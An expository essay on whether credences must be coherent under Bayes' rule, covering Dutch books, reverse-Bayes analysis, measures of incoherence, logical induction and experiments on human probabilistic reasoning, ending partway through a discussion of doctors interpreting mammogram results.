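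The listener must stay unconvinced, because a lifetime of evidence could not overcome the prior. At a million bits a second, the senses take in about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a century. Even if every bit multiplied the odds by a trillion, the total likelihood ratio would have about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> digits, but overcoming the prior takes a ratio with 10<sup>100</sup> digits. Yudkowsky calls such a person "Pascal's Muggle", after Pascal's wager and the Harry Potter word for people without magic. The Muggle would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that present choices could affect a googolplex of future people.

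The Muggle's prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds are always coherent, so no Dutch book can expose the fault. Yudkowsky himself would abandon the prior when the sky opens. He accepts that this is incoherent and attributes it to his limited computing power.

### Working back from imagined evidence

Good's device of imaginary results can catch such priors earlier. Someone who cannot state a prior for a hypothesis imagines some evidence, judges how probable the hypothesis would be given that evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the prior.

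His example is a man who may be telepathic and tries to guess digits from 0 to 9. A telepath gets every digit right, and anyone else gets each one right with probability 1/10, so n correct guesses have a likelihood ratio of 10<sup>n</sup> in favor of telepathy. If 20 correct guesses would make telepathy more probable than not, the posterior odds would be above 1, so the prior odds must be above 10<sup>-20</sup>. If three correct guesses would leave it less probable than not, the prior odds must be below 10<sup>-3</sup>. Making the same judgment for eight or twelve correct guesses narrows the range.

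The device also applies to the coin. Anyone who would believe in a trick coin after 312 heads has prior odds above 10<sup>-94</sup>, so their prior odds were never 10<sup>-100</sup>. They could have found this out before tossing the coin.

The calculation must also include other explanations, such as cheating, which would make 20 correct guesses as probable as telepathy would. If cheating was more probable than telepathy at the start, it remains so after any number of correct guesses. Someone who would not believe in telepathy even after 20 may therefore think cheating is more probable, and their prior for telepathy need not be below 10<sup>-20</sup>. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended Good's device, made this point about reports of extra-sensory perception.

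Pawel and Held (2020), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, report Good's view that Bayes' rule requires only that the prior and the posterior fit together. Savage agreed with Good that for anyone who takes consistency seriously it is "equally legitimate to argue in either direction". The rule does not impose the order in time that the names "prior" and "posterior" suggest.

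### Reverse-Bayes analysis

Statisticians now apply the same reversal to real data. They start from a posterior conclusion, work out which prior would lead to it, and ask whether that prior is believable. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, note the complaint that this lets analysts cheat by choosing a prior that gives the result they want. The complaint is fair if the analyst presents the posterior as a finding, but weaker if the analyst publishes the required prior so that others can judge it against outside knowledge.

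Their running example concerns corticosteroids for hospital patients with COVID-19. In the data they use from the RECOVERY trial, 95 of 324 patients given steroids died, compared with 283 of 683 patients not given them. The odds of death were 0.59 times as high with steroids, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.78. How sceptical would someone have to be before seeing these data to remain unconvinced by them?

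The calculation assumes a bell-shaped prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio, centred on no effect. It finds the width at which the 95% posterior interval just reaches "no effect". If L and U are the ends of the trial's interval on the logarithmic scale, −0.82 and −0.25, the sceptic's 95% prior interval runs from −S to S, where

$$S = \frac{(U-L)^2}{4\sqrt{UL}} = \frac{0.57^2}{4\sqrt{0.205}} \approx 0.18$$

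On the odds ratio scale, this interval runs from 0.84 to 1.19. Sceptics can reject the finding only if they had good reason to think that steroids were unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than about 16%. Such a prior carries as much weight as an earlier trial with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group, which is about twice as many patients as in the RECOVERY data used here. When Held and colleagues pool all seven trials in the example, the limit falls from 16% to 12%, so sceptics have to defend a narrower prior.

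A later study can test the sceptic's prior. Pawel and Held compare how well this prior and one based on the original study predict the results of a replication.

Statisticians also use Good's imaginary data to set priors in the usual forward direction. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a prior for a proportion as a number of successes in a number of imaginary trials. A clinician's prior of 20% could stand for 2 sick patients in 10 or for 20 in 100. If 6 of the next 10 real patients are sick, the first prior becomes 8 in 20, or 40%, and the second becomes 26 in 110, or about 24%. Stating the number of imaginary patients lets others ask whether the clinician's experience justifies it.

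### Coherent people who disagree

These methods show what a prior commits someone to, but they will persuade that person to change it only if he or she finds some of the consequences unacceptable. A clinician who trusts the clinic's records and the colleague who thinks that four in five patients are sick had prior odds that differed by a factor of 16. Their odds still differ by that factor after the strip turned black. As long as they use the same likelihood ratio, evidence can't change the factor, although enough evidence in one direction will bring both credences close to 0 or both close to 1.

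People who disagree about the likelihood ratio can keep moving further apart as they see the same evidence. Suppose two people start with even odds on a conspiracy. One thinks a quiet week is twice as probable if there is no conspiracy, and the other thinks it is twice as probable if there is one. After ten quiet weeks, the first person's odds on a conspiracy are 1:1,024 and the second's are 1,024:1. Each further quiet week multiplies the gap between their odds by four. Both have followed Bayes' rule at every step, though the second person's likelihood ratio is wrong for the same reason as Warren's reading.

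## Whether limited thinkers are required to be coherent

The clinician can repair a faulty triplet with one multiplication. But a person has opinions about thousands of matters, and nobody can check them all against one another. Philosophers disagree about what this means for coherence, and they have taken four main positions:

- Coherence is a strict requirement of rationality. Anyone whose credences break the probability laws ought to change them.
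- Coherence is an ideal for judging credences, but people deserve no blame for missing it.
- Incoherence comes in degrees, and less of it is better.
- Coherence is not a requirement in itself. People should follow their evidence, and if they do, coherence often comes with it.

The case for a strict requirement is that the betting and accuracy arguments apply even to people who find the arithmetic hard. If a clinician has two prices for the same bet, the prices conflict whether or not the clinician could have noticed. An exemption for limited thinkers would also cover everybody, because everyone's thinking is limited. The main objection to the strict position is that nobody can comply with it.

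### The argument from inability

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rationality cannot demand the impossible.
2. Fully coherent credences are impossible for human beings.
3. So rationality does not demand fully coherent credences.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Logic and computer science support the second premise.

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to comply, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, describe Savage's challenge as finding a way to represent uncertainty that lets people learn just by thinking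 or computing. A coherent person learns nothing about logic or mathematics that way, because they were already certain of the result. The review essay *Settling the Unsettled* notes that real people will understandably give an unproved theorem a credence of 0.5.

*Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) shows that the requirement also affects opinions that have nothing to do with mathematics. Suppose a clinician has proved a theorem T but allows a 1% chance that the proof is wrong and T is false, and has a credence of 0.2 that a patient is sick. Since T is a theorem, the claim "T is false or the patient is sick" is logically equivalent to "the patient is sick", so the clinician's credence in it should be 0.2. But a theorem cannot be false, so "T is false" and "the patient is sick" cannot both be true, and by the addition rule the credence should be 0.21. Whichever number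 the clinician chooses, an opinion about a patient is part of an incoherent set.

Two well-known proposals relax the requirement. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person's credences need to respect only the logical relations the person knows. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 treating "this theory implies that result" as a separate proposition, which a person may doubt at first and later discover to be true. But Garber's proposal still requires certainty about every statement that is true solely because of how it uses "and", "or" and "not", and no known method can quickly identify all such statements.

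### The cost of calculation

The second difficulty is the number of combinations. A complete probability distribution over the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions assigns a probability to each of 2<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers, which is over a billion. In *Change in View*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded that people cannot revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because each belief they add doubles the work.

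Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that most of a person's beliefs have no direct bearing on one another. Beliefs about the corner grocery store, for instance, affect beliefs about East Asian politics only through the question of whether the newspaper sold there is genuine. A Bayesian network uses this fact by linking each proposition in a diagram only to the ones that bear on it directly. If each of the 30 propositions depends directly on at most one other, 59 numbers are enough, one for the first proposition and two for each of the rest. In a tree-shaped network, updating time grows only with the length of the longest path.

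Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether the letters in a formula can be assigned "true" and "false" so that the whole formula is true. In the network, a fair coin decides each letter, and a further proposition is true if and only if the formula is. The probability of that proposition is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so calculating the probability solves the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probability to within a fixed error is also NP-hard.

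Some later results went further by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a puzzle of this kind called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. For example, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that if the hypothesis is true, exact calculation can be fast only in networks that are nearly tree-shaped. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), so these results have lost their support. Cooper's proof didn't use the hypothesis. But nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast solutions, because whether P equals NP is still unknown.

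Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case. As Millgram says of such results in general, a problem can be intractable in its worst case but manageable in most of the cases people meet. So the theorem leaves open whether a particular person could make their own credences coherent. That is unlikely, though, because people do not have a tidy diagram of their opinions to calculate with.

Strictly speaking, the second premise is false. A person can easily be coherent about any list of simple claims and their combinations by being certain of one complete story about the world. Each simple claim then has a credence of 0 or 1, and so does every claim built from them with "and", "or" and "not", which the person can work out by checking its parts. This person obeys all the probability laws but can learn nothing, because no evidence moves a credence of 0 or 1. However, people cannot be fully coherent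 and also respect their evidence. If the premise is revised to say this, the argument does not show which of the two demands should give way.

### An ideal without blame

Christensen rejects the first premise instead. People call a paranoid schizophrenic irrational without implying that he could do better, so the ordinary notion of rationality does not depend on ability. It would be wrong to blame anyone for missing an unattainable ideal, but blame is only one kind of assessment. Wishful thinking still counts as a fault even though nobody is completely free of it. Christensen compares coherence to efficiency in cars. Perfect efficiency is impossible, but a car is better the closer it comes to it, other things being equal.

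Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison in *Beautiful Probability*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. No engine working between two heat reservoirs can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, which is an idealized machine. Nobody can power a car with one, but cars still obey the second law of thermodynamics, and an engineer who knows the law will build a better engine. Yudkowsky thinks the exact Bayesian calculation should likewise be treated as a law rather than a tool. People often have to approximate it, but it explains why some approximations succeed and others fail.

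The comparison is limited because an incoherent person can be more accurate than a coherent one, whereas no real engine beats a Carnot engine. The clinician's 0.75 was closer to the clinic's 43% than the coherent colleague's 0.92. Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover this case, because it is about calculations that use all available knowledge, and the colleague's prior ignored the clinic's records.

Zynda's *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996) replies to critics who thought that ideal standards were irrelevant to real people. It argues that an unattainable ideal can be a genuine standard, but only if it comes with an account of what counts as a better approximation to it, so that people who fall short can be compared.

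Christensen doubts the ideal of coherence for a different reason. Suppose someone proves a theorem after having coffee with a friend, checks the proof several times, and then learns from a trusted colleague that the friend has been drugging people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people, who notice nothing wrong with their thinking. Coherence requires the person to stay certain of the theorem. They could easily do so, but it would be irrational, even if they were in the other 1% and their proof was correct. Christensen concludes that the ideal of respecting logic can conflict with the ideal of taking seriously the evidence that one's own thinking is unreliable.

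The same conflict can arise with a triplet. Suppose the clinician multiplies the odds correctly at the end of a double shift and gets a posterior probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. Knowing that tired people make mistakes, the clinician thinks there is a 10% chance that this answer is wrong, in which case the right figure would be about 0.6. Allowing for that chance gives a posterior of 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.45. This does not fit the prior and likelihoods, and a bookmaker could win about 72 cents on a $100 ticket, but the clinician has a good reason for the departure. Christensen thinks that even an ideal thinker could have such doubts, because a thinker who never makes mistakes might reasonably be unsure of that.

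### How incoherent a set of credences is

To measure a person's incoherence, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the person's sure loss by the size of the bets, because doubling every bet doubles the loss without making the person any more incoherent. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that a bookmaker can achieve by choosing the stakes.

In their example, a person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim A and also 0.6 in not-A. A bookmaker sells this person two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.20, gets back $1 and loses 20 cents. The rate of loss is this loss divided by the size of the bets. It is 0.1 if the size means the total of the stakes, which is $2, and 0.2 if it means the largest single stake, which is $1.

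Relative to the largest stake, the bookmaker's best book against the clinician is the four-bet book, which wins $13.50 with a largest stake of $100. That is a rate of 0.135, as given by the earlier formula P(E) × (q − q*), which gives the highest such rate for every faulty triplet. Relative to total stakes, the bookmaker can do better by dropping the $25 ticket on a black strip given sickness and raising the ticket on sickness from $45 to $47.50. The clinician then loses at least $13 on total stakes of $222.50, a rate of 0.058, compared with 13.5/245, or 0.055, for the four-bet book.

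A second kind of measure is the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent set. With squared error, the coherent set nearest to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The set nearest to the clinician's four numbers is about 0.26, 0.94, 0.21 and 0.62, if the error in a conditional credence is counted only when its condition holds.

| | Loss per dollar of total stakes | Loss per dollar of largest stake | Squared distance |
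|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 0.41 in each of three rival claims, one of which must be true | 0.077 | 0.230 | 0.018 |
| The clinician's four numbers | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

The first two rows rank in opposite orders in the first two columns, so "more incoherent" has no clear meaning without a chosen measure. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares several measures and argues that one betting measure and a matching distance measure work best.

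The squared distance from coherence also equals the largest gain in accuracy that a person can guarantee by changing their credences. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A have a total squared error of 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 have 0.50, and the improvement of 0.02 is exactly the squared distance between the two sets. The clinician could likewise lower the penalty by about 0.018 in all four outcomes by moving to the nearest coherent set, and no other set guarantees a larger improvement.

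Schervish and colleagues also apply their betting measure to statisticians who never state a credence. Suppose a statistician takes one measurement to test whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses a 5% significance level. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, that level is the best choice for someone with a prior of 0.76 that the quantity is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the best choice for someone with a prior of 0.67. The instrument's precision has no bearing on the quantity, so the statistician has two prices for one hypothesis, as the clinician did. Measured against the most the statistician could lose on each trade, the rate of incoherence is 0.083.

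Pethick (2025) argues in *Illusions of Degree*, on linguistic and logical grounds, that coherence in general does not come in degrees. This matters little for credences. A set of credences is either coherent or not, and the measures describe how far an incoherent set is from being coherent, much as one line can be closer to straight than another.

### Whether closer is better

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that people who cannot be fully coherent still benefit from being less incoherent, because their credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. She reasons that when a person moves from any incoherent set of credences straight towards the nearest coherent set, accuracy improves whatever the facts are, and the possible sure loss shrinks. Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. Raising both to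 0.21 lowers his total squared error from 0.68 to about 0.67 and his sure loss per dollar of total stakes from 30 cents to 29.

The guarantee covers only that path. If Joshua moved to 0.9 for heads and 0.2 for tails, his credences would be much closer to coherent, but his squared error would rise from 0.68 to 1.45 if the coin landed tails.

Even on the path, the result can be worse decisions. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, supposes that Joshua knows the coin has only a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and offers him a choice:

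| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

By the known chances, G is worth 4.6 on average and F is worth 3.8. G is the better choice for anyone whose credence is below 1/3 in heads or above 2/3 in tails. Joshua's credence of 0.2 in heads therefore favors G, while his credence of 0.2 in tails favors F. If he moves to 0.5 and 0.5, he becomes coherent, but both credences favor F, the worse option. He should move to 0.2 and 0.8 instead, which removes just as much of the possible loss.

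Konek argues that safety from a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, since conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may be equally safe. He proposes measuring practical value with strictly proper penalties, as the accuracy argument does for accuracy. If the two penalties are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence always guarantees an improvement in both accuracy and practical value. This preserves Staffel's general strategy, but a person who has evidence may still do better by departing from the path that guarantees improvement.

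Repairing one triplet can make the whole network less coherent. Suppose a clinician has prior odds of 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 3:1 and posterior odds of 3:1, and makes them fit by raising the credence in sickness from 0.2 to 0.5. The clinician still has a credence of 0.8 that the patient is healthy, so a bookmaker can sell the clinician a $1 ticket on sickness and a $1 ticket on health for $1.30 in total, and pay back only $1. Relative to the largest stake, the rate of incoherence has risen from 0.135 to at least 0.30. To remove the new conflict, the clinician must revise the 0.8, then the opinion that one patient in five is sick, and perhaps also the opinion that the clinic keeps good records.

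*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) raises a further objection about learning. If limited thinkers should be approximately coherent, learning should not undo their efforts to be so. But an incoherent person who updates in the Bayesian way can become more incoherent.

In the screening example, suppose instead that a clinician's credences are 0.2 that the patient is sick and 0.7 that the patient is healthy, so they sum to 0.1 less than 1. The clinician has a credence of 0.42 in a black strip and accepts its likelihoods of 0.9 if the patient is sick and 0.3 if the patient is healthy. After a black strip, the clinician multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by 0.42, which gives 0.43 and 0.50, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.07. After a pale strip, the same method gives 0.03 and 0.84, and the shortfall grows to 0.12. So two clinicians could start with the same credences and follow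 the same rule, and one would end up closer to coherence only because of the colour of a strip.

The clinician could avoid this by dividing by the sum of the two products, which is 0.39 for a black strip and 0.51 for a pale one. The results then always add up to 1. The two methods give a coherent person the same result, but an incoherent person has two different probabilities for a black strip. The objection therefore shows that approximate coherence needs its own theory of learning. De Bona and Staffel (2021) begin to provide one in *Updating Incoherent Credences*. Because conditionalization is not defined for people who start out incoherent, they extend the two-day betting argument to find a property that update plans should have whether or not the starting credences are coherent.

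Getting closer to coherence can also cost accuracy when a person has little time to think. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of judging which of two cities is larger. One quick method is to go through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable, and to choose the city that wins on the first clue where they differ. A more careful method is to continue until one city is two clues ahead. Suppose three cities have these scores:

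| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clues 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The quick method ranks C above B and B above A. The careful method makes A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, which is impossible. Yet the careful method is likely to be more accurate, because one unusual clue can no longer decide the answer. The evidence for this is indirect. A method that requires a very large lead amounts to counting all the clues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression. The example also concerns comparisons, not numerical credences, but it makes it plausible that a person who uses several rough methods, each suited to different problems, will sometimes contradict themselves and may still be right more often than someone who sticks to one.

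### Logical induction

Some researchers have looked for a standard that a limited thinker could fully meet. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose one for computer programs that reason about mathematics.

They had a good reason not to require coherence, since no computer program can have coherent credences in all the sentences of arithmetic while being certain of the usual axioms. If one did, someone could use it to go through the sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation, whichever was more probable given the earlier choices. The result would be a consistent theory that settled every question in arithmetic, but a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a theory.

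Their alternative is a market. Each day the program publishes prices for sentences such as "the millionth digit of pi is 7", and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences over time. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling at the published prices that a computer can work out in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. Each day, a trader's shares are valued in every way that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A program that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

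The standard resembles the Dutch book criterion but uses weaker opponents. A trader has limited computing time and has to keep winning, whereas an ordinary bookmaker may know all of logic and needs to win only once.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by describing one, a program that simulates more and more traders, caps each trader's losses, and merges them all into one. There are always prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, and the program searches for them.

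Every logical inductor's prices converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach $1 as the list goes on, even if their proofs take far longer to find. If no fast method can predict some sequence of digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents along that sequence. This gives some support to the person in Savage's example, who would like to have a credence of 1/10 without doing the calculation.

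The standard does not require coherence on any particular day. Suppose that one day the price is 18 cents for "sick and black", 24 cents for "healthy and black", and 24 cents for "black". Garrabrant and colleagues define a conditional price as a ratio, so the price of "sick" given "black" is 18/24, the clinician's faulty 0.75. A trader can buy "black" for 24 cents, sell the other two for 42 cents, and keep 18 cents at no risk. If the prices disagreed by that much every day, the trader could gain without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually correct them. But the correction can come arbitrarily late. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not stop a program from being a logical inductor, so it could have a faulty triplet for its first million days. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem shows that a computer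 can in principle approach coherence while it is still working out the logic, but it does not help someone who has to choose a number today.

### Following the evidence instead

The fourth position starts from the idea that people with inconsistent opinions often have better things to do than repair them. Harman (1984) argues that logic does not tell people what to infer. A clinician who believes that the strip is black could also infer that the strip is black or the moon is made of cheese, and countless similar claims, but this would only clutter the mind. Even the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions, because people who notice that their beliefs conflict sometimes lack the time or ability to find the mistake, and may sensibly keep most of what they believed. Vineberg, in *Coherence and Epistemic Rationality*, adds that incoherence does not always involve fallacious reasoning. For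 example, someone can have a credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem without having made a bad inference.

Bacchus and colleagues point out that avoiding a sure loss does not require coherent credences. Someone offered a bet that risks $2 to win $1 on heads, and another on tails at the same odds, can see by deduction alone that the pair loses a dollar whatever happens, and turn it down. This helps limited thinkers because checking the bets on offer is much easier than checking a whole network of credences. Checking the four-bet book takes a table with four columns. But this check works only on packages of bets, so a clinician who keeps a credence of 0.75 may still treat a patient who would be better off without treatment.

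In a series of papers from 2005 onwards, Niko Kolodny argued that coherence matters only indirectly. If two beliefs contradict each other, the evidence does not support both, so anyone who holds both lacks sufficient reason for at least one of them. The problem is that unsupported belief, and the contradiction is only a sign of it. On this account, the clinician's 0.75 is wrong because the clinic's records support 3/7. Deciding that half the patients were sick would restore coherence but would not help, because the records would still support 3/7.

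For credences, Kolodny's account needs the further premise that the evidence always supports coherent ones. A critic can also object that the account leaves out a separate fault, because accepting all three numbers in an incoherent triplet seems wrong even for someone who doesn't know which one the evidence fails to support. Kolodny can answer that this person has reason to look for the unsupported number, but then checking the triplet against Bayes' rule is a useful test, even if failing it is not a fault in its own right.

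In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton denies the further premise. He thinks that evidence sometimes supports claims in a way that probabilities cannot represent. In his example, which comes from Richard von Mises, we know only that a mixture contains between one and two parts of wine to each part of water. If we spread credence evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the probability that this ratio is at most 1.5 is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the probability of the same claim is 2/3. The evidence does not favour either way of measuring. Norton concludes that it supports every possible range equally, including a range and the combination of that range with another, which breaks the addition rule for probabilities.

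Someone with such opinions is open to a Dutch book. If the possible mixtures are divided into three ranges, each range has the same support as its negation, so an even-money bet on each seems fair. But a person who bets $1 on each range wins one bet and loses two, for a net loss of $1. Norton thinks the mistake is to accept bets on such terms. But refusing is not always possible. A person may have to decide whether to add more water, and Norton's neutral support doesn't help with that decision.

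Norton also has a general objection to proofs that credences must be probabilities. The premises of a valid proof are together at least as strong as its conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion should doubt the premises too. The Dutch book argument, he says, already assumes probabilities when it assumes that each person has a single fair price for every bet. He recognizes that a similar complaint might seem to refute any argument in philosophy, but replies that his objection applies only to deductive proofs of claims that could have been false. Even with that limit, the objection would count against good arguments. A conclusion can be surprising even when each premise seems reasonable, and the fact that it follows from them can be a good reason to accept it. Joyce's accuracy argument, which starts from the premise that coherent credences are permissible, is an example.

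Opinions can also avoid contradiction without fitting together well. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that philosophers have wrongly treated "coherent" as meaning "not incoherent". Random, unrelated attitudes don't conflict, but they don't support one another either. On their view, coherence depends on support, which ties it more closely to the evidence than a consistency test does. Someone who is certain of an arbitrary story about the world passes the probability test even though no evidence supports the story.

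None of these writers has to defend the faulty triplet. Norton, for example, accepts probabilities wherever the facts warrant them, as they do when a clinic has counted its patients and recorded the colour of their strips.

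## How closely people and language models follow the rule

Real people make the same mistake as the fictional clinician with the faulty triplet. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have given people a prior and some evidence and compared their posteriors with the answer from Bayes' rule. Computer scientists now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Counting errors can help us judge how hard the rule is to follow and whether breaking it does any harm, but it cannot show whether anyone ought to follow it.

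### Grether's regression

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In 1980 the economist David Grether used this fact to turn Bayes' rule into a statistical test, with a coefficient in front of each term:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \alpha \times \log(\text{prior odds}) + \beta \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

An experimenter gives people many problems with different priors and likelihood ratios, then finds the α and β that best fit each person's answers. Both equal 1 if the person's triplets are coherent. If α is below 1, the person neglects base rates, and if β is below 1, the person underuses the evidence.

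The clinician's faulty triplet fits α = 0 and β = 1, which describes someone who reports the likelihood ratio and forgets the prior. It also fits α = 1 and β = 2.26, which describes someone who uses the prior properly but treats 3:1 evidence as if it were 12:1. One triplet is not enough to distinguish these errors, so experimenters have to vary both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

People err in opposite directions on two classic problems. The psychologist Ward Edwards described one in 1968. A bag holds either 700 red chips and 300 blue ones or the reverse, with equal probability, and 12 draws with replacement give 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the probability of the mostly red bag between 0.7 and 0.8. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30:1, so the right answer is 0.97. The prior odds are even, so their exponent α has no effect, and the exponent β on the likelihood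 ratio is between 0.25 and 0.41.

In the other problem, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. The prior odds of 15:85 and the likelihood ratio of 4:1 give posterior odds of 12:17 that the cab was Blue, a probability of 41%. People typically answer 80%, making the same mistake as the clinician.

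Bordalo et al. (*How People Use Statistics*) find it striking that people make such errors even when given every number they need, and that the errors change from one version of a problem to the next. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey of experiments, "Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases", found that people on average give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence.

The regression has two limits as a test of coherence. First, the experimenter supplies the prior and the likelihood ratio, and a participant may not accept them. Someone who suspects that Blue cabs have more than their share of accidents, enough to make the two colours equally likely, can coherently answer 80%. Second, the coefficients are averages, so if half the participants overreact and half underreact, both coefficients can equal 1 even though no triplet is coherent.

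### Weak and strong evidence

Benjamin surveyed more than 500 experimental treatments in which people saw signals of equal strength in either direction, and concluded that the dominant error was underusing the evidence. But when people saw just one such signal, its probability under the hypothesis it favoured was never below 3/5. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker signals in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

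In an online experiment, 500 participants learned that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. One deck had a share p of diamonds, and the other had the same share of spades. Participants saw the suit of one card and gave a percentage chance for each deck. Because the priors are even, the correct probability for the deck richer in that suit is p, so neglecting the base rate doesn't change the answer. To vary the strength of the evidence, the experiment used 16 values of p, from just over 0.50 to about 0.95.

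Participants moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence, and the switch came at a p of about 0.64. The average response fits the formula

$$\text{perceived log ratio} = 0.88 \times (\text{true log ratio})^{0.76}$$

By this formula, a card that should raise the credence to 0.52 raises it to 0.53, and one that should raise it to 0.90 raises it only to 0.83. If the formula held for the clinic's strip, a clinician would treat the 3:1 ratio as about 2.6:1 and reach 0.39 instead of 0.43, a far smaller error than forgetting the prior would cause.

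Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people know which way the evidence points but only roughly how strong it is, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. Consistent with this, participants who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, or had less practice at the task, erred more in both directions. The explanation fits the view that coherence is an ideal people approximate, because shifting a rough estimate towards a typical value follows from Bayes' rule. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, though, and even an accurate description of how people think doesn't show that they should think that way.

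A follow-up experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 found the same pattern and modest neglect of base rates. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each change in the score. They overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to fourth-quarter ones.

In betting and financial markets, nobody knows the true likelihoods, so Augenblick and colleagues used a test that doesn't need them. The test measures a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is their credence. For a coherent person who conditionalizes, the expected squared change in credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the clinic example, a credence of 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.16. For a clinician who plans to move to 3/7 or 1/29, depending on the strip, the expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty are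 both 0.038. For one who moves to 0.75 instead of 3/7 after a black strip, the expected squared change is 0.143, more than twice the expected fall in uncertainty of 0.062.

The data covered over 5 million trades on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and information was weak, but by the right amount or too little as the outcome approached. These prices combine many traders' opinions with their attitudes to risk, so they do not show that any particular trader was incoherent.

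People's errors depend on more than the strength of the evidence. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when they had to infer a hidden state but overreacted when they had to forecast an outcome. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, combine limited attention with imprecision in a model that predicts more overreaction in complex environments.

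### Medical tests and natural frequencies

In 1982 the physician David Eddy reported how doctors interpret a mammogram. In his example, a woman has a 1% chance of breast cancer before the test. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8.25:1 and raises her probability of cancer to 7.7%. In an informal sample, about 95 of every 100 doctors gave an answer near 75%. With that likelihood ratio, 75% would be correct only if her chance of cancer before the test were about 27%. Eddy thought that doctors were confusing the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test.

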